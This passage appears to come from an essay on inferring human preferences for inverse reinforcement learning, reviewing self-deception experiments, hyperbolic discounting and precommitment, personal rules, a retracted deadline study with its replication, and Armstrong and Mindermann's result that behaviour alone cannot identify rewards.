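Most of the students denied having tried to influence the result. Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020) gives the number as 29 of the 38 and reports that about 60% of these 29 thought they had a healthy heart. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe the few who admitted trying as pessimistic about their hearts, while a 1993 release from the Stanford University News Service describes them as less confident in the diagnosis. These reactions differ, because people who know they faked a test should learn nothing from it and so be no more worried than before, unless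 they took the need to fake it as a bad sign.

The deniers who felt reassured resemble people who take their own acts at face value, and the admitters resemble people who take their motives into account but signal anyway. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there were only about nine admitters.

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many deniers consciously believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance, while unconsciously believing they had. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, replies that the unconscious belief explains nothing. The students only had to want a healthy heart and believe that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. Mele compares them to a woman who enrolls in law school because she wants her parents' love, but who believes that she simply wants to be a lawyer. If Mele is right, a learner can't discover these people's true motive by asking more cleverly,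 because they have no accurate belief to report. Denial is also easy to sustain when the behavior involves pain. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that most people think they can't control their pain thresholds, so a change in tolerance doesn't feel deliberate.

The design rules out the possibility that students were trying to impress the experimenter by looking tough, because those in the second group took their arms out sooner. It doesn't by itself rule out that they wanted to look healthy. That motive would be ruled out only if the students thought the person timing them didn't know whether a longer or a shorter time was a sign of good health.

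Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the cold-water experiment. The closest is *Effort denial in self-deception* (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014), which used a different trait. Women changed how much pain they tolerated when the change was supposedly a sign of how good their skin would be in later life, but their ratings of their own effort went the opposite way. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where participants searched for hidden pictures in what they believed was a test of self-control.

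Fernbach and colleagues explain this with a mixture of beliefs, in which people attribute an act partly to their own free choice and partly to causes beyond their control, and shift the weights to suit themselves. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a woman starts out 50% sure that her skin will age well. An involuntary rise in tolerance would make her 90% sure, and a deliberate one would leave her at 50%. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that the rise was involuntary, she ends up 80% sure. If she puts that chance at 25%, she ends up only 60% sure. Denying the effort therefore makes her more confident that her skin will age well, even if she doesn't deny it completely.

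Some corrections based on self-reports therefore make the inference less accurate. If a designer asked people how hard they tried, and subtracted that effort before inferring how much they dislike the pain, someone who endured more pain and reported less effort would seem to mind it even less than the uncorrected data suggest.

### Paying to confirm a guess

The cold-water students gave up comfort, which is hard to measure in money. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ran an experiment in which self-deception cost money. They asked 85 Princeton students, none of whom could read Korean, to classify each of 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like." The correct answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said, and each correct answer earned 2 cents. Students got no feedback on their accuracy.

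In the second phase, the same characters came up in a new random order. Students guessed whether each one would be male or female before seeing it, then classified it again after seeing it. A correct guess and a correct classification each earned 2 cents. In one group, a $40 bonus also went to the three students with the most accurate classifications, while in the other it went to the three with the most accurate guesses.

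Suppose a student guesses "male," and the next character is one she earlier judged female. If she now calls it male, she can feel that she guessed correctly. But the earlier group had already fixed the answer, so reversing her judgment can't make her guess more accurate and can only make her classification less accurate. If her first judgments are right 62% of the time, about the average in the experiment, reversing one costs her 24% of 2 cents, or about half a cent. In the group with the classification bonus, it also lowers her chance of winning $40.

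| Second classification | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first, and matches the guess | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Same as the first, but contradicts the guess | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Reverses the first to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Reverses the first and contradicts the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |

The last row gives a baseline for error, because students had no motive to abandon an earlier judgment that agreed with their guess. Reversal rates, calculated from the table, show the effect more clearly. With the classification bonus, students reversed their earlier judgment 40% of the time when this would confirm the guess, and 22% of the time when it would contradict it. With the guess bonus, the rates were 49% and 16%. Tests of each student separately found a statistically significant tendency to confirm guesses in 53% of students with the classification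 bonus and 73% of those with the guess bonus.

A learner that assumes the student reasons causally could explain a reversal in two ways. If it doesn't know how she sees the character, it will infer that she now thinks the character looks male. If it relies on her earlier judgment, it will infer that agreeing with her own guesses is worth at least half a cent to her each time.

That second explanation is harder to dismiss than Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest. Moving the bonus from guesses to classifications reduces the value of believing that a guess was right, but it also makes a wrong classification more expensive. Someone with a fixed taste for consistency, who gets no good news from a confirmed guess, would also reverse fewer judgments under the classification bonus. Someone whose guess influenced what they saw would do the same if the bonus made them look more carefully. A third group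 with no bonus would have helped. Its members would lose only half a cent by reversing a judgment, like those with the guess bonus, so a taste for consistency predicts the same rate of reversals in both groups, while self-signaling predicts a higher rate with the guess bonus.

Students' confidence ratings provide some separate evidence for self-signaling. Confidence rose after they confirmed a guess and fell after they contradicted one, although a random guess carries no information about the character. The 20 students with a moderate bias became more confident when they confirmed a guess. The 30 with the strongest bias didn't, but they lost some confidence when they contradicted one. They were also unusually quick to confirm. People should behave this way if they discount the good news they give themselves but still fear bad news. On average this group "confirmed" 76% of its guesses, which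 is hard to believe for a random sequence. But Mijović-Prelec and Prelec didn't measure awareness directly, and the loss of confidence was only marginally significant.

The accuracy of the group with the strongest bias fell from 66.2% in the first phase to 62.8% in the second, while the other students' accuracy rose slightly. Over 100 characters, the drop cost about 7 cents.

The wish to impress an experimenter is a less likely explanation here than in the cold-water experiment, because guessing a random sequence takes no skill and the researchers could compare every answer with the key. Students may still have wanted to look consistent, though, either to others or to themselves.

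### Vague feedback and good excuses

If self-signaling requires people to overlook their own effort, it should be harder when they can see exactly what they did. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments. They asked participants to track dots on a screen as quickly as possible, and told some that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. Participants adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when the feedback described their performance in vague terms, but not when it gave precise values.

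A causal learner would infer from the vague condition that people told that speed was a good sign minded the effort less than people told the opposite. It would infer no such difference from the precise condition. The wording of the feedback doesn't change how tiring the task is, so a designer could treat the gap between the two conditions as a rough measure of the diagnostic motive.

People who allow for their own motives when they interpret their acts still signal to avoid bad news, so if many participants had reasoned this way, some of the effect should have remained under precise feedback. The effect disappeared, which suggests that most participants took their performance at face value, and could do so only while they had room to misread it. People should also be more tempted to fake stronger evidence, but how much the feedback revealed about intelligence made no difference, which fits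 the signaling model poorly.

Comparing vague and precise feedback also helps test whether participants only wanted to impress the researchers, because they would have had as much reason to do so with either kind. However, they may have worried that faking would be easier to spot when the numbers were exact, so the comparison weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

An excuse seems to work much like vague feedback. In three experiments, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin, in *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, found that some people rated a task they had done well at as more important than one they had failed. These people also cheated on math problems, but only when they could pass the cheating off as unintentional. A questionnaire meant to measure self-deception didn't predict who would cheat, so a learner probably couldn't use one to decide whose choices to correct. But an excuse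 protects a person's reputation as well as their self-image, and these experiments don't separate the two. A causal learner would attribute the cheating to a desire for whatever a high score brought.

Diet tracking is an everyday example. PsyPost's *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier study finds* describes four studies by a researcher named Dommer, one of which asked 379 undergraduates to imagine three days of meals and log the calories. Only some of them had exact figures for each meal, and Dommer reasoned that the others would be more tempted to pick flattering numbers. A program that inferred preferences from a log with flattering numbers would underestimate how much the person wants to eat. People without exact figures may also guess low by mistake, so the two groups should be compared with care.

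People can keep believing a flattering conclusion for a while after the evidence contradicts it. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (Chance and colleagues, 2015) gave 36 people a test with the answers available, followed by three tests without them. Although they could see before the second test that it had no answers, they predicted higher scores than they got (a standardized difference of 0.73). The gap shrank to 0.35 on the third test and 0.20 on the fourth, where it was no longer statistically significant. A control group that never had the answers showed no such gap. Some of the overprediction could have been meant to mislead the experimenter, since people who cheated on the first test would reveal it by predicting a low score on the next. A learner that treats the predictions as honest would infer that these people were overconfident, which would be wrong if they were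 hiding their cheating rather than deceiving themselves.

### Menus and gifts

The experiments described so far used invented traits or unfamiliar tasks. Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch studied ordinary shopping in a 2007 manuscript, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe. Their goods were either "virtues," such as apples and organic pasta, or "vices," such as cookies and steak. Choosing an apple over a cookie is a sign of self-control, but choosing an apple over a pear isn't. Dhar and Wertenbroch found that people would pay relatively more for a virtue when the menu also contained vices, and relatively more for a vice when the menu contained only vices.

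A learner that assumes people want goods for their effects would not predict this, because an apple tastes the same whatever is next to it. If the learner sees only mixed menus, it will overestimate how much people like apples and underestimate how much they like cookies. A system that used these estimates to stock someone's kitchen would buy too much fruit, at least if the goal is for the person to enjoy the food.

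Menus that offer only one kind of food could help a learner estimate outcome utility, because people choose freely between two kinds of cookie but their choice reveals little about their willpower. What people pay for cookies on an all-cookie menu, and for apples on an all-fruit menu, should therefore be closer to what they would pay if buying either food revealed nothing about them. These menus don't remove the signal completely, because people can usually buy nothing, and buying a cookie instead may be a sign of weak willpower.

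The menu effect has other possible explanations besides self-signaling. An apple may look healthier beside a cookie, or a shopper may pick the apple over the cookie to look disciplined to anyone watching. Hiding the choice from other people would help rule out the second explanation but not the first.

Charitable giving is harder to interpret because a gift has real effects. Ronit Bodner found that people adjust their pledges to charity in the direction that reflects well on them, according to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec. A causal learner would interpret a larger pledge as greater concern for the people the charity helps. It could check this by offering the same donation in a form that reveals less about the donor, such as a default payment that most people leave in place. But defaults also change behavior for other reasons. Cashman and Prelec argue in *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic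 Games* that self-signaling can also explain some apparently irrational behavior in games between several players. It is hard to isolate self-signaling in such games because the other players are also an audience.

### When the effect is likely to be large

If reversing a classification costs a student half a cent and makes her 10 percentage points more confident that her guess was correct, the reversal is worthwhile if she values being right at 5 cents or more. If the same gain in confidence cost $50, she would have to value being right at $500 or more. Self-signaling should therefore be most common when the act costs little. The results with Korean characters are consistent with this, since students had a weaker tendency to confirm their guesses when mistakes could cost them the bonus, but that change also made the good news of a correct guess less valuable. None of these experiments varied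 the cost alone.

The evidence that vagueness matters is better, because Sloman and colleagues manipulated it directly and the work on excuses supports the same conclusion. People who misjudge their own effort can take reassurance from an act that an outsider would dismiss.

The trait also has to matter to the person. Most of the experiments used things people care about a great deal, such as health, intelligence and self-control. But the students with the Korean characters cared mainly about a chance to win $40, so the hoped-for news needn't be about anything deep. The model even allows for a lifetime of sacrifice if the trait matters as much as salvation did to a Calvinist, though no laboratory can test this. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, in *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, describe the experimental literature on self-deception as limited.

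Many of the choices a learner could most easily observe are ambiguous and take little effort or money, such as logging a meal, skipping a workout or rounding up a bill for charity.

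## Precommitment and personal rules

People sometimes limit their own future choices by locking savings away, leaving a credit card at home or signing a contract to pay a fine if they miss a goal. If their preferences never changed, they would gain nothing by this, because keeping an option they won't want does them no harm. Limiting their choices makes sense if they expect to want something different when the time comes to choose.

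The way people discount delayed rewards can cause such a change. IRL programs usually assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so its weight after t steps is γᵗ. Under hyperbolic discounting the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive, so it falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Hyperbolic discounting, like every kind except exponential, can lead people to reverse some preferences merely because time has passed, and experiments have found such reversals.

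### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying is worth −1. One step later the person can exercise, which is worth −16, or go home. Exercise brings a benefit of 30 one step after that, and going home is always worth 0. With k = 1, the value of joining and exercising, as seen from the start, is

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has joined, the value of exercising is

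−16 + 30/2 = −1

The plan is better than going home when the person makes it, but worse when the time comes to carry it out. At the start, the benefit gets two-thirds as much weight as the effort, and two-thirds of 30 is 20, which is more than 16. When the effort is immediate, the benefit gets only half as much weight, and half of 30 is 15, which is less than 16. Under exponential discounting, the ratio of the two weights would always be γ.

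A resolute person keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so they join and exercise. A naive person works out the best plan again at each step and takes its first action, without foreseeing that they'll abandon the plan. They join and then go home without exercising. A sophisticated person predicts what they will do later and chooses accordingly. They know that if they joined they wouldn't exercise, which is worth −1, so they never join. All three have the same reward and discount functions.

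### What a learner infers from each person

Skalse and Abate leave the effects of assuming the wrong discount function to future work, so the inferences here are derived from their example. Suppose a learner knows the true rewards, assumes exponential discounting and perfect choice, and tries to infer γ. Joining and exercising is better than going home if

−1 − 16γ + 30γ² > 0

which is true when γ is above about 0.59.

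| Person | What they do | Discount factors that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | Above 0.59 |
| Naive | Joins and goes home | None |
| Sophisticated | Never joins | Below 0.59 |

The sophisticated person looks very impatient. With the inferred γ of 0.59, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value, but this person really values it at 9%. A system that used the inferred γ to plan their pension would save far too little. If the learner instead fixes γ at 0.9 and infers the benefit of exercise, it will conclude that the benefit is worth less than 19, so the person will seem to care less about their health than they do.

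No γ fits the naive person's choices, because going home after joining requires a γ below about 0.53, and someone that impatient would never have paid for the membership. The learner therefore has to change the rewards. For a person who goes home either way, joining is worthwhile only if buying the membership, or being a member, is pleasant in itself.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't remove this error. In Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-rational version of the naive person, with β = 1, the person joins 73% of the time and then goes home 73% of the time. A learner that assumes exponential discounting can reproduce both rates exactly, whatever γ it uses, by changing two rewards. It values the membership at 1 instead of −1, and the benefit of exercise at 15/γ (about 16.7 if γ is 0.9) instead of 30. A system that acted on this reward function would renew the membership every year and never encourage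 the person to use it.

A resolute person's behavior in a situation can depend on whether they planned for it beforehand. If a friend gave them a day pass at the gym door, their decision would start there, and they would go home because exercising would be worth −1. If they had planned the visit, they would exercise. Most IRL programs assume that a person's policy depends only on the current state, so they would have to treat this difference as noise.

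### Why the right discount function isn't enough

Even if the learner had the correct discount function and knew that the person was naive, it couldn't recover the rewards from this behavior. Suppose someone else enjoys buying the membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). Like the naive person in the example, they value joining at 1 at the start and exercising at −1 once they have joined, so they join and go home at exactly the same rates. But a system that used a γ of 0.9 to work out what would be best for each of them in the long run would recommend exercise only for the original person.

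Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present, then for every reward function there is another that leads to the same behavior under one discount function but different behavior under the other. A learner that sees only the behavior therefore can't work out what the person would do if they discounted differently. The theorem holds for Boltzmann-rational versions of resolute, naive and sophisticated people. It covers nearly every situation that must end after a limited number of steps, because it requires only that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one later state.

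The theorem concerns choices in a single environment, so offering new options can help tell the two people apart. If both could sign a free contract that committed them to exercise after joining, the naive person would be indifferent, because they expect to exercise anyway, while the person who only likes buying memberships would avoid it.

### What a contract reveals

The sophisticated person can make better use of a contract, such as one that adds an immediate penalty of 2 for going home after joining. Exercising is still worth −1 when the time comes, but going home is now worth −2, so they exercise and never pay the penalty. Viewed from the start, joining and exercising is worth 1, so they will sign, even if the contract adds 0.5 to the price of membership.

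No one who discounts exponentially and foresees their own choices would pay extra for this contract. The penalty would add nothing if they were going to exercise anyway, and it could only hurt them if they weren't. A learner that assumes exponential discounting and perfect choice must therefore infer a taste for the contract itself, worth at least 0.5.

A learner with the right behavioral model could learn a lot from the same choice. Suppose it knows all the costs and the discount function, and knows that the person is sophisticated. The person refuses an ordinary membership, which shows that the benefit of exercise is less than 32, since otherwise they would join and exercise without a penalty. They accept the more expensive contract, which shows that the benefit is more than 28.5. The true value is 30. This inference works only if the person understands their future behavior.

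### Personal rules

Many people rely on resolutions instead of contracts, such as jogging twice a week or smoking only after meals. No one enforces these rules, and following one on a single occasion usually brings little benefit, so it isn't obvious why anyone keeps them. Prelec and Bodner point out that a single low-calorie salad doesn't make anyone slim, because slimness results from a long-run policy that nobody can adopt in one decision.

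The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains personal rules by what people predict from their own choices. A person treats today's choice as a precedent, so giving in today makes them more likely to give in next time. A series of rewards therefore depends on one decision.

The gym example shows why that helps. Suppose the person can exercise at every step, and each session takes effort valued at −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later. Today's session is worth −1, but the next one, seen from today, is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. If today's choice reliably predicts the next, exercising is better than going home. Today's session only has to raise the expected chance of the next one by more than 50 percentage points, or of each of the next four by about 13 points. Someone who discounted exponentially would gain nothing from this, because if today's session weren't worthwhile, the later ones wouldn't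 be either.

In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) say that Ainslie doesn't clearly explain why a lapse today should make another more likely, although his writing suggests that people are learning about the strength of their own will. Besides a bias toward the present, their model of this process assumes that people don't know how strong their willpower is and can't accurately recall how strong an earlier temptation felt. People therefore have to judge their willpower from what they did.

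The following version uses made-up numbers. On Saturday morning, a person can take the day off, which is worth 20 right away, or start a demanding project. In the afternoon, they feel a craving to stop. Giving up is worth 22 in total. Persevering brings 60 later, but the effort is a loss of 20. In the moment, that loss feels like 30 to a strong-willed person and 39 to a weak-willed one. Before subtracting effort, persevering brings 38 more than giving up, so if only Saturday mattered, the strong-willed person would persevere and the weak-willed person would give up.

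On Sunday morning they face the same choice again. The 20 from a day off is now so tempting that it feels like 25. If p is the probability they give to being strong-willed, they start the project only if

40p + 22(1 − p) > 25

which means p > 1/6. Suppose p was above 1/6 to begin with. A remembered lapse on Saturday would prove that they are weak-willed, so they would take Sunday off and get 20. Without that memory they would at least start, and get 22 even if they gave up. Let m be the chance that they'll remember a lapse. Ignoring ordinary discounting between the two days, a weak-willed person perseveres on Saturday if

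39 ≤ 38 + 2m

so m must be at least 1/2. On Sunday afternoon there is no later day to protect, and the weak-willed person gives up.

A learner that considers only the direct payoffs will conclude from Saturday's choice that the craving feels like less than 38, and Sunday's choice will contradict that conclusion. It also can't tell weak-willed from strong-willed people on Saturday, because both persevere. The model implies that people who keep records of their lapses should show more self-control, since records make lapses harder to forget. A learner could wrongly conclude that keeping an exercise diary makes exercise more pleasant.

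### How a rule differs from a contract

A contract changes what happens later by adding a penalty or removing an option, regardless of what the person believes about themselves. An IRL program can represent this with an ordinary transition function and reward function.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, keeping a personal rule affects what a person later believes about their willpower, and therefore what they do. This gives even a causal reasoner a reason to keep the rule, although the rule doesn't change payoffs or remove options, and willpower itself is fixed. A learner could represent the effect by including self-confidence in the state, but it would have to infer self-confidence because it can't observe it.

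On a purely evidential reading, today's choice and later ones result from the same settled character, as with Prelec's smoker, so today's choice indicates what the later ones will probably be without influencing them. Of the three reasons for restraint, only the one based on self-confidence depends on the person remembering today's choice.

| Reason for restraint today | What links today to later choices | If the person is sure to forget today's choice |
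|---|---|---|
| Contract | A change in payoffs or options | The reason remains |
| Rule based on self-confidence | A change in what the person later believes | The reason disappears |
| Rule based on evidence alone | A shared cause, such as character | The reason remains |

The difference also matters for a system designed to help people. Bénabou and Tirole show that outside enforcement can leave people less able to control themselves later. In the example, someone who thinks they have only a 10% chance of being strong-willed won't start the project on Sunday unless something raises their confidence. If a system forces them to persevere on Saturday, they learn nothing about their willpower, so their confidence stays at 10%.

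### Evidence that people follow such rules

Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether linking choices together makes people more patient, in an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe. For each participant, they found two sums of money such that the person preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one in 16 days to the smaller one in 10 days. Participants then faced the immediate choice again, knowing they would get the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third of them switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46% switched, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants had to make all five choices at once, 84% switched.

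The last group's decision fixed their later payments, so it worked like a contract. The other two groups were not bound in this way, so their greater patience fits Ainslie's account. However, some people may have switched only because they valued the two sums almost equally, and those who heard the suggestion may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also can't show whether people thought today's choice would influence the later ones or only predict them. A learner that saw only the isolated choices would infer that all these participants were impatient.

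Personal rules can also be too strict, and some people commit in advance to indulging themselves. Kivetz and Simonson (2002) offered people a choice between cash and a luxury of equal or lesser value, such as a massage. About 25% chose the luxury, and they explained that they would otherwise have spent the cash on something like rent. When the prize was credit toward groceries, only 8% turned down the cash. A learner that assumes people can spend cash however they like would infer that those who chose a massage valued it more than anything else the money could buy. But they expected that if they took the cash, they wouldn't spend it on a massage.

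Some work habits may also be personal rules. Camerer and colleagues (1997) found evidence that many New York cabdrivers stop for the day once they have earned a target amount, so they work longer when customers are scarce. One explanation is that they use the target to keep themselves from quitting early. A learner that weighed each hour separately would conclude that the drivers value free time less on bad days. But Bénabou and Tirole note that a later study by Farber disputes the finding.

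### A retracted study of deadlines

When people bind themselves, a learner needs to know whether they have understood their future behavior or made a mistake. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), in which Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch studied people who could set their own deadlines. They reported that many people chose deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these helped somewhat, but less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. This suggested that people know they procrastinate but only partly know how to correct for it.

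*Psychological Science* retracted the paper on September 2, 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). In the proofreading experiment, people with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly corrected 136 errors on average, against 71 for people with only a final deadline. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) found that 18 of the 20 people in the final-deadline group had a "twin" with identical scores on all three texts. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up.

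The other main experiment was more directly about self-knowledge, because it compared students who spread out their own deadlines with students who didn't. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson concluded that someone had altered the final grades of 13 of the 49 students who set their own deadlines. In the recalculated grades, students who spread out their own deadlines scored lower than students with imposed deadlines (84.9 against 88.8). The original paper had reported that spreading them out closed much of the gap with imposed deadlines.

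Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, accepted that the results were false and asked for the retraction. Ariely (2026) wrote in *An Update* that he could not answer the questions about the data from the surviving records or from memory.

### Do people who bind themselves know what they need?

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025), published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people. Participants had three weeks to find errors in three tedious texts. They earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. Hyndman and Bisin randomly assigned each participant a single final deadline, evenly spaced deadlines or the option to set their own.

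About 90% of the people who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. This is strong evidence that people want deadlines, because an earlier deadline can only add penalties for someone who discounts exponentially and foresees their own choices. But the three groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in errors found, days late or money earned. Since nearly everyone who could choose a deadline did so, comparing them with people who had only the final deadline comes close to measuring how chosen deadlines affected the people who wanted them, and there was no detectable benefit.

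The comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Hyndman and Bisin based their sample size on the original results, which were implausibly large. With about 41 people in each group, a simple two-group comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one. But an earlier run with 120 people gave virtually identical results, which makes a large benefit unlikely.

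Deadlines can do harm because they take away the chance to work at a better time. Burger and colleagues (2011), whose experiment Hyndman and Bisin summarize, offered people $95 to study for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded without intermediate deadlines, but only about 40% did when they also had to complete about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In an earlier experiment of their own, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) found that people with strict deadlines put off the work until shortly before the deadline and then couldn't finish because they had misjudged how hard it was. So someone who correctly foresees that they will procrastinate could still choose a deadline that makes them less likely to finish.

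Wertenbroch calls the demand for commitment fairly robust and cites field studies of a savings product in the Philippines and a contract for quitting smoking, among others. His earlier work, as Bénabou and Tirole describe it, found that stores sell "vice" products in smaller packages at a premium, and that shoppers respond less to quantity discounts on them. A learner that ignored self-control would infer that these shoppers don't much want a second pack of cookies, when they may be buying one pack because they would eat both if they bought two. But demand alone doesn't show that people have chosen the right commitment.

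A learner can learn more from whether people keep the commitments they choose. In the gym example, a penalty of 0.5 is too small to make the person exercise. A sophisticated person would refuse such a contract, but someone who underestimated the temptation might sign it, skip the gym and pay the penalty. Repeated penalties are evidence of error, but a learner that rules out error will infer that the person likes being fined.

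But people can break commitments even when they know themselves well. In the replication, even the group that submitted the most texts submitted only 52% of them. Some people may have overestimated their willpower, but others may have sensibly given up once they found out how frustrating the texts were. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher could ask people before they start how likely they are to finish, then offer the same deadlines again afterward. Those who had misjudged the texts should revise their estimates of the work, while those who had misjudged their willpower should ask for a stronger penalty or stop accepting one that doesn't work.

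## What choices alone cannot reveal

In many of the problems so far, two descriptions of a person differ on what the person wants but predict the same behavior. For example, someone who leaves the sure box may dislike it or may reason evidentially, and someone who never joins a gym may be impatient or may foresee that they wouldn't go. Mathematical results show which of these ambiguities more data can resolve, and how much the inference depends on what the learner assumes about how people choose.

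### Any wants fit any conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a learner that already knows a person's whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do. It still has to split the policy into a reward function R and a behavioral model p, which they call a planner. The planner maps every possible reward function to a policy, and a pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the person's actual policy.

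Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function R fits a person's behavior when paired with some rule p for turning rewards into policies. To prove this for any R, let p be the rule that produces the person's actual policy whatever the person wants. So even complete knowledge of someone's behavior rules out no reward function unless the learner also restricts p. They treat this as an instance of Hume's point that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

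Armstrong's forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the problem with a simple machine that presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The machine's goal may be to press button 0, with X overriding that goal as coercive brain surgery might. Its goal may instead be to press button 1, with X releasing it from a constraint, or X may change the goal. We can't tell which is right even if we know the machine's entire algorithm. One reader objected that a retractable pen also behaves differently after someone presses a button, yet nobody thinks the pen wants anything. This is a fair objection to the example, but people who choose between boxes of money do want something, and the theorem applies to them too.

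A system that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of harm. Its regret is how far its policy falls short of the best policy for the person's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose one of two acts is worth 1 to a person and the other is worth −1, and the system doesn't know which is which. The largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1, and favoring either act gives more than 1 if that act is the bad one.

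### Preferring simple explanations

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. By this measure, three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are about as simple as any pair that fits.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
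|---|---|
| Does what they in fact do, whatever they want | Nothing: every reward is 0 |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever they in fact do, 0 for anything else |

The middle row describes the person as never making a mistake, while the bottom row describes the same person as making the worst possible choice every time.

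These degenerate pairs are simple because a short program can build them from any other pair that fits. The program applies p to R to get the policy, then writes it into either the behavioral model or the reward function. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, where c is small. A program can also reverse any pair by adding two minus signs. "Likes money and chooses the best act" then becomes "dislikes money and chooses the worst act," which predicts the same choices and is about as short.

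The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is a single 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which the steps above add at most c bits. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison. A designer would have to know the true pair already to rig a language in its favor.

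But two pairs that are "about as short" as each other can differ greatly in probability. A simplicity prior typically halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. Twenty bits is very little next to a full description of human behavior, and the theorem doesn't establish which pair is shorter, so a simplicity prior might still favor the true pair. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it gives little reason to rely on the prior, because switching from one ordinary language to another can easily change the lengths by more than 20 bits.

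Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair has to specify how strong each bias is and, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible, but a reasonable pair could still be among the simplest if the shortest way to generate someone's conduct is to represent what they want and how they reason.

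Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. Penalizing slow programs doesn't rule out the pair that attributes no wants to the person, because that pair runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the behavioral model also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

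People work out each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, because the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. This seems right, and it limits what the theorem shows, since a learner can infer wants if somebody gives it suitable assumptions. But shared assumptions are less useful for Newcomb's problem. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who misses a train didn't want to miss it, but philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is a mistake.

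### Two descriptions of a one-boxer

Two people who like money might both take only the opaque box when the predictor is right 90% of the time. One might reason evidentially, while the other reasons causally but would pay $5,000 to avoid taking the sure box.

Their choices in the standard problem are identical, but a few changes to it would separate them.

| Situation | Reasons evidentially | Reasons causally, dislikes the sure box |
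|---|---|---|
| 90% predictor, $1,000 in the sure box | One box | One box |
| A coin toss decides whether to fill the opaque box | Both boxes | One box |
| The person sees inside the opaque box before choosing | Both boxes | One box |
| 90% predictor, $10,000 in the sure box | One box | Both boxes |

These tests work only because the dislike is a fixed $5,000. A reward function can depend on the state, and the state can include how the opaque box was filled and what the person has seen. Let R be the predictor's accuracy. Evidential reasoning favors one-boxing by

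(2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − (the sure sum)

A causal reasoner might dislike taking the sure box by an amount worth exactly (2R − 1) × $1,000,000, which is $800,000 with a 90% predictor and nothing with a coin toss. If that dislike also disappears when the person can see inside the box, they match the evidential reasoner in every row of the table. In a Boltzmann-rational model, they also make the same mistakes equally often, so no further choice of this kind could distinguish the two.

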